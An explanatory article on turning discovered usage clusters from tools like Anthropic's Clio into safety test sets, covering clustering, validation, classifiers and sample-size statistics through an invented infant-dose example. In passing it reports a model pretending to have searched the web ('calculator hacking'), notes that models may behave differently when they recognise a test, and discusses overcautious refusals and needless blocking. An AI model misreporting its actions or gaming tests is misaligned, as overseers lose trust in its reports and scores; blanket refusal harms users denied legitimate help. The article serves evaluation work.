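# Building AI safety test sets from newly discovered usage patterns

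## What usage clusters are and why safety tests are built from them

A usage cluster is a set of conversations between people and an AI model that software has grouped by similarity. Analysts identify each cluster by a short title and a summary of one or two sentences. Companies that run chat assistants use clusters to learn what people do with their products, because production traffic (real users' exchanges with a released model) contains too many conversations for staff to read, and many of them are private.

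Some clusters describe uses that the company never tested. Before releasing a model, a company measures its behaviour on test sets, which are fixed collections of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. People have to think of every item, so they can miss some uses. When real traffic reveals a use that nobody thought of, and a wrong answer there could hurt someone, the company has a reason to build a new test set. This takes more work than it might seem, mainly because a cluster contains no prompts.

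The best-documented tool for making clusters is Clio, built by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's design and includes most of the instructions it gives to models. The idea of grouping chats by similarity and having a model summarise each group is slightly older. *Urania* (2025), a paper on a similar tool with more formal privacy guarantees, traces the idea to work from 2023. Anthropic (2026) has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", but research papers still use the older name.

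### How Clio forms a cluster

A run begins with a sample of conversations. For its published overview of general use, Anthropic sampled 1,000,000 conversations from its chat website, Claude.ai, over eight days in October 2024. To study a narrower topic, an analyst can first have a model screen the sample with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic asked whether each conversation related at all to American politics or voting.

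A model then answers a set of questions, called facets, about every conversation. One facet is "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" Others cover the conversation's language and how concerning it is on a scale from 1 to 5. An ordinary program computes a few more, such as the number of turns. For open-ended facets, the instructions limit the model to two sentences and forbid names, places and all other proper nouns. Clio's later steps use those sentences instead of the conversations.

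Next, an embedding model turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The list works like a position in space, and sentences with similar meanings land near each other. Clio groups the positions with k-means, a standard algorithm. The analyst chooses a number k; the algorithm places k centres, assigns every sentence to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats the assigning and moving until little changes. In effect it looks for a low value of

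$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$ and $x$ is the position of a sentence in it. Anthropic's k can run to many thousands. It keeps the exact values secret, since they would help an abuser to work out how much coordinated activity could pass without forming a cluster of its own.

K-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contain k natural groups, and Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clean gaps. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that one topic can be split among several. The boundaries of any cluster are therefore partly arbitrary. They also depend on which facet of the conversations is clustered. Clustering by the user's task would put most questions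 about medicine doses close together, while clustering by prompting style would scatter them.

A larger model then names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Thousands of titles are too many to browse, so the model also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 neighbouring clusters, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. The target number of clusters at each level is the number at the level below multiplied by $(n_{top}/n_{base})^{1/(L-1)}$, where L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the base, ten at the top and three levels, this ratio is one tenth, so the middle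 level has about 100 clusters.

Finally, a model checks the cluster summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, nearly all of it for extracting the facets.

One of their worked examples shows how much detail this process removes. It comes from WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release. A user asked, with a spelling mistake, for a caption for a reel about why local small businesses should use video marketing. The facet summary described this as a request for a caption about the benefits of *digital* marketing. The conversation then joined a cluster under a top-level category about marketing strategy. The cluster's title, "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", is too general for anyone to reconstruct what the user typed.

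Much of the loss is deliberate, because Clio has four privacy layers:

- the instruction to leave private details out of the facet summaries
- a minimum number of distinct accounts and of conversations per cluster
- the same instruction again when the model describes the cluster
- the final audit

In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated grader found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the facet summaries and none of the cluster summaries. This result comes from one sample, and Clio has no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a system releases. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack designed to extract private information from Clio's output.

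### What the analyst gets

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what a team outside Anthropic received from Clio. The Stanford team wrote its own facets, and Anthropic ran them on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 and returned 891 clusters. Each cluster's record held its size, a description, the distribution of every facet within it, and tables that crossed the facets in pairs. The team could draw fairly specific findings from these records, such as that the AI worked with minimal or no human input 58.7% of the time in conversations about making presentation decks. But the team could not examine any individual conversation, which it lists among the study's limitations.

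Suppose a company analyses 1,000,000 conversations and finds a cluster of 2,400 titled "Work out medicine doses for infants". The summary says that users asked how much of common fever and pain medicines to give a baby. The analyst can see which languages they used and how long the conversations ran, but not whether a typical parent gives the baby's weight, says how strong the syrup is, or mentions that the baby already had a dose two hours ago. The right answer may depend on those details. A second run with new facets ("does the user state the child's weight?") could count how often each detail appears, and Clio is cheap enough to make that worth doing. But it would still not produce a prompt that anyone could give to a model.

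### Research runs and safety runs

Everything above describes Clio as Anthropic uses it for research. The company's safety teams use a version with different rules, and Tamkin and colleagues are open about how much the rules differ. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* makes the same distinction more briefly.

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
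| Minimum cluster size | Yes, for accounts and conversations | None |
| Privacy audit of cluster summaries | Yes | None |
| Link from results to accounts | None | Possible |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes outside researchers or the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Access to raw conversations | None | Designated reviewers, for conversations flagged as policy violations |
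| Traffic | Consumer accounts | Consumer accounts and some traffic from developers' own applications |

Safety runs drop the protections because they are meant to catch abusers. A minimum cluster size could hide a small group of them, and the company could not act on results that were not linked to accounts. In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts requested search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but reviewers investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

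A test set can draw on either kind of run. A research run supplies a topic, and people or models then write new prompts about it. Anthropic has used this method to correct its models' needless refusals. A member of the Clio team, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, explained that Anthropic looks at the topics of the relevant clusters, hires people to write examples in those areas and generates others with a model, without using the actual conversations. Those examples were for training, but tests can be written the same way. According to the *Clio* entry in an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, usage clusters informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in an evaluation of the model's preferences. The digest's *Task Preferences* entry describes the tasks as synthetic.

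In a safety run, authorised reviewers can open the conversations, so they could copy real prompts into a test set. But engineers run test sets, graders read the answers, and outside contractors may see both. Copying users' messages would expose private text to many more people than the few with permission to read it. A company can avoid this by running the test inside the restricted environment, removing identifying details first, or having the reviewers describe the conversations in general terms so that others can write the test prompts.

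The research route looks like the natural choice for the infant-medicine cluster. Reviewers are allowed to read conversations that someone has flagged as violations, but a parent who asks about a dose hasn't violated any rules. Many of the uses that most need a test are also legitimate, and are dangerous only if the model gets the answer wrong.

### The case for testing on discovered uses

Tests written in advance cover only the risks that someone imagined. In Tamkin and colleagues' words, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "can only test for issues we think to look for". Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, gives the launch of Claude's computer-use feature as an example. Anthropic tested the feature before launch, then ran Clio on real traffic to look for harms the tests had missed. Neither the post nor the paper names a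 harm found this way, so the example is better evidence of what Anthropic intended than of what Clio found.

Firmer evidence comes from Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations and compared two measures for each cluster: how often the classifiers flagged its conversations, and how concerning a Claude model rated their content. The measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed pointed to classifier errors that would have been hard to guess. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation of it. They also flagged job seekers' résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The comparison treats the model's rating as the truth, so some disagreements may be errors in the rating, but it is hard to see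 how the Dungeons & Dragons flags could have been right.

Software engineers had a similar idea in the 1980s, when John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and his colleagues developed the operational profile, a full list of the things a system does with the probability of each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, argued that the profile should guide testing. Musa (1996) wrote in *The Operational Profile* that the original aim was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use. In his worked example, from StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, fax calls receive 85 (17%) of the 500 test cases for a call-forwarding system. By 2021, testing from operational profiles was established practice for conventional software and supported by industry standards, but *Reliability Assessment and Safety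 Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) described it as "in its infancy" for machine learning. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, applies it to automatic train operation and calls for test sets that are complete for the conditions of use and representative of them.

Musa could list a phone system's operations because engineers had designed them. A chat assistant has no such list, since users can type anything, and clusters are about the nearest thing to one that a company can get. This matters for any claim that a model is safe. As *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) points out, conclusions drawn from random tests about a deployed program's reliability assume that the operational profile is accurate. Write the overall failure rate as

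$$R = \sum_i p_i f_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of traffic that use $i$ accounts for and $f_i$ is how often the model fails at it. An assessment that leaves out a use has in effect set its $p_i$ to zero. A new cluster is evidence that this was wrong.

The invented cluster also shows why a rare and dangerous use needs its own test set, even after the profile is corrected. The cluster makes up 0.24% of the sample. If the model fails in 20% of conversations about infant doses and 1% of all others (numbers again invented), the overall failure rate is 0.9976 × 1% + 0.0024 × 20%, or about 1.05%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference from 1%, yet 480 conversations in the sample would contain a bad answer about a baby's medicine. A general test set of 500 items allocated strictly by use would also miss the problem, because it would include only about one item on infant doses. Musa's answer was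 to allocate effort by criticality as well as by frequency. *DeepSample* (2024) cites a related earlier finding that, when testing neural networks, simply imitating real inputs can waste much of the labelling effort on cases that an accurate network already gets right.

A drawback of building tests from clusters is that they come late. By the time a cluster exists, thousands of people have already relied on the model's answers. A company might reasonably accept this delay for questions about infant doses, since the test protects everyone who asks the next model. For a harm that must not happen even once, the company has to rely on tests written in advance, and Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as a complement to those tests.

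They also say that Clio cannot prove that a use is absent. A summary may leave out part of a long conversation, a small topic may be grouped into a larger cluster, and someone determined to hide a use may succeed. Research runs can miss uses for other reasons too. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 concerns some dangerous use. A sample of a million would contain about ten of them, too few to form their own cluster if the minimum size were 50, the example figure in *CLIOPATRA*. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that use would occur about a hundred times daily without ever getting its own cluster. The published research runs also exclude business customers, so they would miss a use confined to hospital software, for example. And because Clio finds patterns across many conversations, Tamkin and colleagues consider it no use for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

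### From the invented cluster to a test set

Suppose the company decides that infant doses deserve a test. It first has to confirm that the cluster matches its title and decide which behaviour counts as a failure. The number of relevant conversations will probably change as it does so. In the invented case, a classifier built later to find these conversations identifies 3,600 in the same million, so at least a third were in other clusters. (Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster, and Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.) The company then needs a sample that represents all 3,600, including the short, vague and misspelt requests, and test prompts that resemble parents' real questions without exposing any parent's identity. Somebody has to decide what a safe answer is when the user has not given the baby's weight, and a grader has to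 apply that decision consistently to every model under test. The company also has to check the scores against live traffic, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It has to keep the prompts out of training data, or later models will score well because they were trained on them. Someone also has to replace the prompts as medicines and parents' habits change.

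## Checking that a new cluster is real and deciding what to test

A new cluster needs to be checked before a company builds a test set from it. Suppose a cluster's title says that people were working out medicine doses for infants, and the cluster contains 2,400 conversations. A model wrote that title after reading a sample of summaries written by another model, and the cluster's size depends on where an algorithm happened to draw a boundary. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's output as preliminary, a source of leads that someone has to validate before basing a decision on them. If many of the 2,400 conversations are about toddlers or pets, the company's experts will spend their time on the wrong questions.

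### What Clio's accuracy figures cover

In 2024, Clio's developers mostly tested how well it sorted chats by topic, and it did well. For the largest test, they chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a Claude model split each one into narrower topics and write 19,476 artificial chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a similar set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which probably worsened both the artificial chats and the sorting.

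They also reviewed real output by hand, checking 5,904 assignments across 183 clusters. About 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these were near misses, such as a request to analyse a stock that ended up in a cluster about business case studies. The titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of clusters from flagged traffic.

These are good results, but they don't show that a narrow cluster contains every chat that belongs in it. The artificial test would have counted a chat about a baby's dose as correct if it reached the right broad category, no matter which of the many health clusters it passed through. The hand review looked at the chats inside each cluster, so it could not find any that were missing.

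In August 2026 Anthropic also told researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which the 2024 paper never validated. The figures come from facets that describe a conversation's topic. The 3% figure therefore gives some support to a cluster titled "Work out medicine doses for infants", but none to one titled "Assistant gives overconfident dosing advice". The model's ratings of how concerning a conversation is were checked separately, and on 200 conversations they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the reviewers' ratings.

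### How a cluster can mislead

A facet's question can itself distort the clusters. A model that has to answer the question for every conversation will find an answer even when the conversation offers no basis for one. In Anthropic's example, a facet asks about the user's attitude to running, and the model concludes that someone asking for book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. The consequences are worse when a facet asks what the assistant did wrong, because the model then finds a fault in every conversation and the clusters make ordinary traffic look full of faults. Anthropic withheld all of one facet's results from a research team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had produced misleading clusters.

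Titles also tend to describe the worst conversations in a cluster. Clio's instructions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude already tends to find a problem when asked to describe one. Anthropic has seen legal guidance labelled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats labelled "overconfidence". In the invented case, a title such as "Seek unsafe medicine doses for babies" might be based on a few alarming conversations among hundreds of routine ones.

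A cluster's size is also unreliable, because one use can be split over several clusters if the model describes it in different ways. Some parents' questions might end up under "calculate a dose", some under "read a medicine label" and others under "treat a fever". Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so questions about infant doses could share a cluster with questions about doses for cats. Roughly 10% of conversations cover several topics, and a parent who asks about sleep, then a rash, then a dose may be counted only under sleep. The summaries make this worse, because their main fault in the 2024 review was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations with several topics.

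A second run also shows how stable the cluster boundaries are. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) reports that repeated runs of a different clustering method produced very stable clusters for most sets of conversations. The exceptions were a set about insurance, which could reasonably be sorted by underwriting task or by the type of business being insured, and a set about code, which could be sorted by type of question or by programming language. If conversations about infant doses form a group in one run and are split between "fever" and "medicines" in the next, the use may still be real. The data allow more than one sensible division, and the company has to choose the one it needs.

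### Writing a rule and counting with it

Anthropic advises counting with a fixed-category classifier and using open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. The classifier needs a written inclusion rule. For the invented cluster, a first version might include any conversation in which the user asks how much fever or pain medicine to give a child under twelve months, or how often to give it, even if most of the conversation is about something else. It would exclude questions about older children, animals and fictional patients.

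Small choices of wording can move many conversations in or out of a cluster. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives and excluded requests for objective information. That rule would probably include "How much should I give my five-month-old?" but exclude "What is the infant dose?", although the same parent could have typed either.

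Researchers usually find such problems by trying the rule on conversations they are allowed to read. For a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic ran two pilots on WildChat. The first sample contained many requests for content such as advertisements for coaching businesses, rather than for coaching itself, so the team excluded content creation. It also merged psychotherapy with counselling because the two overlapped too much. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the final instructions, which offer six categories and an "other" option with examples of what belongs there. The filters reduced about 4.5 million conversations to 131,484.

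Without the "other" option, the classifier would have the forced-answer problem again, but models can also choose such an option when a definite answer exists. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic problems and added "Unknown" as a choice. Every problem had a definite answer, yet the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had much the same effect. On multiple-choice exam questions, the extra option made little difference. The result may not carry over to sorting conversations, which is a different task from solving logic problems, but it is a reason to prefer several named categories ("dose for an infant", "dose for someone older", "other question about an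 infant's health", "none of these") to a choice of yes, no or unsure.

The classifier also has to see enough of the conversation. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot, classifies one randomly chosen user message per conversation but shows the model three others, because a message such as "give me 10 more" can't be understood alone. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) assigns topics from only the first five exchanges to save money. That is reasonable for a survey of general use, but it would miss a parent who doesn't ask about the dose until the eighth exchange.

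Then people label some conversations themselves and compare. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) tested a classifier of twelve health intents on 100 conversations from four countries, which one of the researchers labelled without seeing the model's choice. They agreed on 82%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so the study also gives Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

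$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.17}{1 - 0.17} \approx 0.78$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement. By the usual conventions, 0.78 is substantial agreement. But *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of bias against homeless people, points out that a classifier can agree well with people overall and still count too many or too few cases of a category. Its remedy is to report the agreement together with the difference between the category's prevalence according to the classifier and according to the human labellers.

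For a rare use, this gap can be very large. Suppose that 3,600 conversations in the million are about infant doses. If the classifier wrongly includes 1% of the other 996,400, it adds nearly 10,000 false cases and makes the use look almost four times as common as it is. Even an error rate of one in a thousand adds about 1,000. A labelled sample of 100 random conversations would not reveal the problem, since it would probably contain no infant doses. The labellers need a sample with many conversations that the classifier accepted and some that it narrowly rejected, and they need permission to read them. Anthropic has used conversations that users sent in as feedback, and WildChat is open to anyone, though both may hold few questions about babies' medicines. WildChat also leans towards casual and creative use, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories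 on Claude traffic.

The 2025 study shows a way to look for missed cases without reading anyone's messages. Anthropic took a separate sample of 116,015 conversations and asked a broader question, whether each one was emotionally significant. Of the emotionally significant conversations, 86% also fell into one of the six categories. The team then used Clio to cluster the conversations and examined the clusters where the two classifications disagreed most. These clusters often involved medical information, dream interpretation and poetry analysis, which the study had deliberately excluded. A company could do the same here by finding conversations that mention both a baby and a medicine, then clustering the ones its rule rejected.

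### Precision and recall of the invented cluster

Suppose that the classifier passes these checks and finds 3,600 conversations about infant doses. Comparing its answers with the original cluster gives the following counts, all invented:

| | About infant doses | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 2,160 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Elsewhere | 1,440 | 996,160 | 997,600 |
| Total | 3,600 | 996,400 | 1,000,000 |

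Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs, and recall is the share of the use that the cluster caught:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{2160}{2400} = 90\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{2160}{3600} = 60\%$$

The conversations inside the cluster look fairly good, but the missing 40% is a bigger problem because those conversations are probably different in kind. Clio groups conversations by their summaries, so the cluster collects the ones where the dose was the main subject. The other 1,440 are more likely to include parents who mentioned the dose in passing, or who asked about a fever first and the syrup later. A test written from the cluster alone would be tidier than real use and probably easier, so the company should draw its sample from all 3,600 conversations.

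### Deciding whether the use needs its own test

An analysis produces thousands of clusters, too many for a company to build a careful test for each. The obvious way to choose is by volume. In the 2026 guidance study, Anthropic measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in about 38,000 conversations. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38%, but the company worked on relationships, where it was 25%, because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, and about 1,100 of those conversations were sycophantic.

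Counting failures works when they are about equally bad, but an overdose for a baby is far worse than a flattering answer about a text message, so the company also has to weigh severity. A rough measure of what is at stake is $n \times f \times s$, where $n$ is the number of conversations, $f$ the failure rate and $s$ the harm a typical failure does. Nobody can measure $s$ precisely, but it is clearly far higher for the overdose. Severity also depends on whether anyone will catch the mistake. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, who might have caught it. In the same study, Anthropic lists infant care instructions and medication dosage among the high-stakes questions it saw, and says it plans to build evaluations for those domains.

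The failure rate is hard to measure properly because doing so requires the test that nobody has built yet. A few dozen made-up questions are enough to find out whether the model fails often, but not to establish that it is safe. Even with no failures in 30 attempts, the true rate could be nearly 10%, which would mean about 350 bad answers among the 3,600 conversations.

For some uses, the company can choose what to test by comparing concern ratings with safety-classifier flags (r = 0.71), the same comparison that revealed the missed translations and the Dungeons & Dragons false alarms. It can rank clusters as candidates for tests, starting with those where the two disagree most. In Tamkin and colleagues' data, a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes had a high concern rating, but the classifiers flagged only 31% of it. A missing flag doesn't show whether the model complied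 or refused, so this cluster suggests a test for harmful answers. The classifiers also flagged too many harmless conversations about choosing profile pictures, which suggests a test for needless blocking.

This method would almost certainly miss the infant-dose cluster. The concern scale runs from "completely benign" to explicit threats of violence, and a parent with a feverish baby belongs near the bottom. Nothing in the conversation would trigger the safety classifiers either, so the cluster would sit among the safe ones. To find uses where a wrong answer is the danger, the company needs another facet, perhaps "If the assistant's answer were wrong, how badly could someone be hurt?", with an option for no plausible harm. Answering that question takes judgement, so the facet would need its own check against human labels.

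The company may also have a suitable test already. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for finding out. A model writes three example questions from a description of a use, the tool finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 public benchmark suites, and the same model discards those that are off topic. Coverage varied widely between uses that sound almost the same. When the researchers searched for items about writing a function in Python, a model judged 87% of the results relevant, compared with 10% for the language Go. Searches for everyday tasks, which the researchers derived from Clio's clusters, did worse than searches for academic subjects (56% against 89%), possibly because the benchmarks contain few items about everyday tasks.

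Existing test items that resemble a new cluster may not cover it, since two tests on one topic can measure different abilities. Diddee and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions about Hinduism with passage-completion items on the same subject, and some of the top models on the multiple-choice questions ranked nearly last on the completion items. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) similarly found that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while real users want practical knowledge and structured explanations. A search for test items on infant doses might likewise return exam questions for doctors that state the baby's weight and offer four answers. A model could get all of them right and still give a dose to a parent who never mentioned the weight.

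So the invented use qualifies. It makes up 0.36% of conversations, which alone would not have put it high on the list, but a mistake could seriously injure a child, and exam questions do not cover the way parents ask.

### The specification

Before writing or collecting prompts, the company should write down whose conversations the test represents, which behaviour it measures and what counts as harm. The definition of harm has to include harm from saying too little. If only overdoses count as failures, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though it leaves parents to guess. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of sycophancy towards people who care for patients, reports separately on whether models provide care that a patient needs and whether they withhold inappropriate care. The errors in its cases include giving unnecessary acid-suppressing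 medicine to a baby who spits up and failing to assess a patient with persistently low blood oxygen for oxygen at home.

For the invented test, the specification could be as short as this:

| | Infant-dose test (invented) |
|---|---|
| Population | Consumer conversations, in any language, in which a user asks how much of a fever or pain medicine to give a child under twelve months, or how often |
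| Excluded | Older children, animals, fictional patients |
| Behaviour tested | The model's response to the dosing question, including whether it asks for a missing detail that could change the dose |
| Harm from answering | Too large a dose, a repeat dose too soon, or reassurance when the baby needs a doctor |
| Harm from withholding | Refusing, or only saying "ask a doctor", when the user has given enough information for a safe answer; too small a dose |

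The test then needs some prompts where the model should give a dose and others where it should hold back until it knows more or send the parent to a doctor.

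## Drawing a sample that represents the cluster

In the invented analysis, a classifier has found 3,600 conversations about medicine doses for infants, and the company needs several hundred of them for the test. It may put the selected conversations into the test set in some form, or use them as a guide for writing new prompts. Either way, how it selects them determines which parents the score applies to.

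### The sampling frame

A sampling frame is the set of conversations a sample can be drawn from, after all exclusions. It can be much narrower than a product's traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, estimates how often a new model will misbehave by having it respond to real conversations from an earlier release. The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and listed what it left out. Clio's research runs have similar gaps. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers and organisations with zero-retention agreements, and Anthropic drew its 2026 runs for outside researchers only from Free, Pro and Max accounts.

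| Conversations left out | OpenAI's study | Clio research runs | Infant-dose questions lost (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | Enterprise | Team and Enterprise | Staff at a children's clinic |
| Developers' own applications (API) | Yes | Yes | Parents using a pharmacy's chatbot |
| Chats with file attachments | Yes, for technical reasons | Not a stated exclusion | Parents who photograph the syrup's label |
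| Temporary chats | Yes | Not a stated exclusion | Parents who want no record of the question |
| Users who don't share data for model improvement | Yes | Only for Claude Code, a coding tool | Privacy-conscious parents |
| Company employees | Yes | Not a stated exclusion | Very few |

The photographs are probably the biggest loss for the infant-dose test. A syrup's strength is printed on its label, so a parent who can send a picture has no reason to type it. A model could misread the label and then correctly calculate a dose for the wrong strength. A sampling frame that excludes attachments contains no such conversations, so a larger sample only makes the company more certain about parents who type. The company should either add "text only" to the test's specification or write some photo prompts by hand and report their score separately.

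### Turns, conversations or accounts

The company can sample single messages, whole conversations or accounts, and the choice affects how much heavy users count. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly, which suited their aim of reporting misbehaviour per 100,000 responses. With this method, a conversation with 40 turns is 40 times as likely to be drawn from as a conversation with one turn. In some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's outputs and kept the latest one from each conversation, which still favours long conversations. In others, they sampled conversations directly, so long and short ones counted equally. For its 2026 guidance study, Anthropic filtered a million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000.

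Suppose a health blogger keeps testing the same question and is responsible for 360 of the 3,600 conversations. A random draw of 600 conversations would include about 60 of hers. If the model gets her question wrong, those conversations could raise the failure rate by as much as ten percentage points. A random draw of accounts would include her at most once.

The right unit to sample depends on the claim the company wants to make. Sampling turns measures the share of responses that are bad, sampling conversations measures the share that contain a bad response, and sampling accounts measures the share of users who receive one. For infant doses, the company mostly wants to know how many babies are at risk, and accounts are the closest proxy it can count. It could draw accounts, then one conversation from each, then one turn in which the user asks about a dose, since a random turn from a long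 conversation would often be about sleep or a rash. The drawback is that a parent who asks during ten illnesses counts no more than a parent who asks once.

If the sample does contain several conversations from one account, they carry less information than the same number from different people. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

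$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of conversations per account, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two conversations from the same account. $\rho$ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the conversations always pass or fail together. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For example, if 600 conversations come from 150 accounts, four from each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and the effective sample size is 240.

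The formula assumes accounts of equal size, and a single heavy account shrinks the effective sample more than it predicts. When accounts are unequal, $m$ becomes the sum of the squared account sizes divided by the total number of conversations. If the blogger supplies 60 of the 600 conversations and 540 other people supply one each, $m$ is (60² + 540)/600 = 6.9. The design effect is then 3.95, and the effective sample is about 150. Keeping only one of the blogger's conversations would leave 541 conversations from 541 different people, a far better sample.

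The same arithmetic applies when the company has a model answer each prompt several times. Ten answers to each of 60 prompts make 600 answers, but if answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as about 109 independent answers.

### How many conversations the test needs

A company might hope to skip all this by taking a large random sample of its traffic and looking at whatever infant-dose questions turn up. At 0.36% of traffic, 100,000 random conversations would contain about 360 of them. Suppose a model answers all 360 safely. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

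$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 360 clean answers the limit is about 0.8%, so there could still be as many as 30 bad answers among the 3,600 conversations. Sampling 600 clean answers only from the infant-dose conversations lowers the limit to 0.5%, and reaching 0.1% takes 3,000. The rule holds only if there are no failures. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/$n$, or 0.8% for 600 answers.

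If the company expects some failures and wants to measure their rate, it needs a different calculation. To estimate a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, it needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.01^2} \approx 750$$

Comparing two models takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of telling a model that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time, the company would need about 2,300 prompts for each model. It would need fewer if it gave both models the same prompts and their failures overlapped.

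OpenAI had a harder problem, because it also wanted to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined yet. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the smallest rate $\theta$ for which

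$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

With $N$ at about 700,000 conversations, $\theta$ is roughly 0.003%, or 20 expected occurrences. If one occurrence were enough and there were only one new kind, the formula would reduce to the rule of three and give 0.0004%. The assumption that the audit catches everything above ten occurrences is generous. The evidence for it is one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit would have found this behaviour before release, but the behaviour was fairly common.

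About 2,520 of 700,000 conversations would concern infant doses. A new kind of failure that occurred only in those conversations would have to affect about 0.8% of them to reach OpenAI's threshold. So for this use, the full audit would be about as sensitive as a dedicated test of 360 answers with no failures.

### Strata and weights

A random draw from the 3,600 conversations can still leave important groups too small. Suppose that 80% of the conversations are in English, and that the model fails in 1% of the English ones and 6% of the others. A random sample of 750 would contain about 150 conversations in other languages, including about nine failures. The company would know the failure rate for those languages only to within about four percentage points either way.

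In stratified sampling, the company divides the frame into groups, called strata, and decides how many conversations to draw from each. It could take 375 in English and 375 in other languages, which narrows the second margin to about two and a half points. But it can't then simply pool the results. The pooled sample would have a failure rate of 3.5%, the plain average of 1% and 6%, although other languages make up only a fifth of real use. Each stratum has to count according to its true share:

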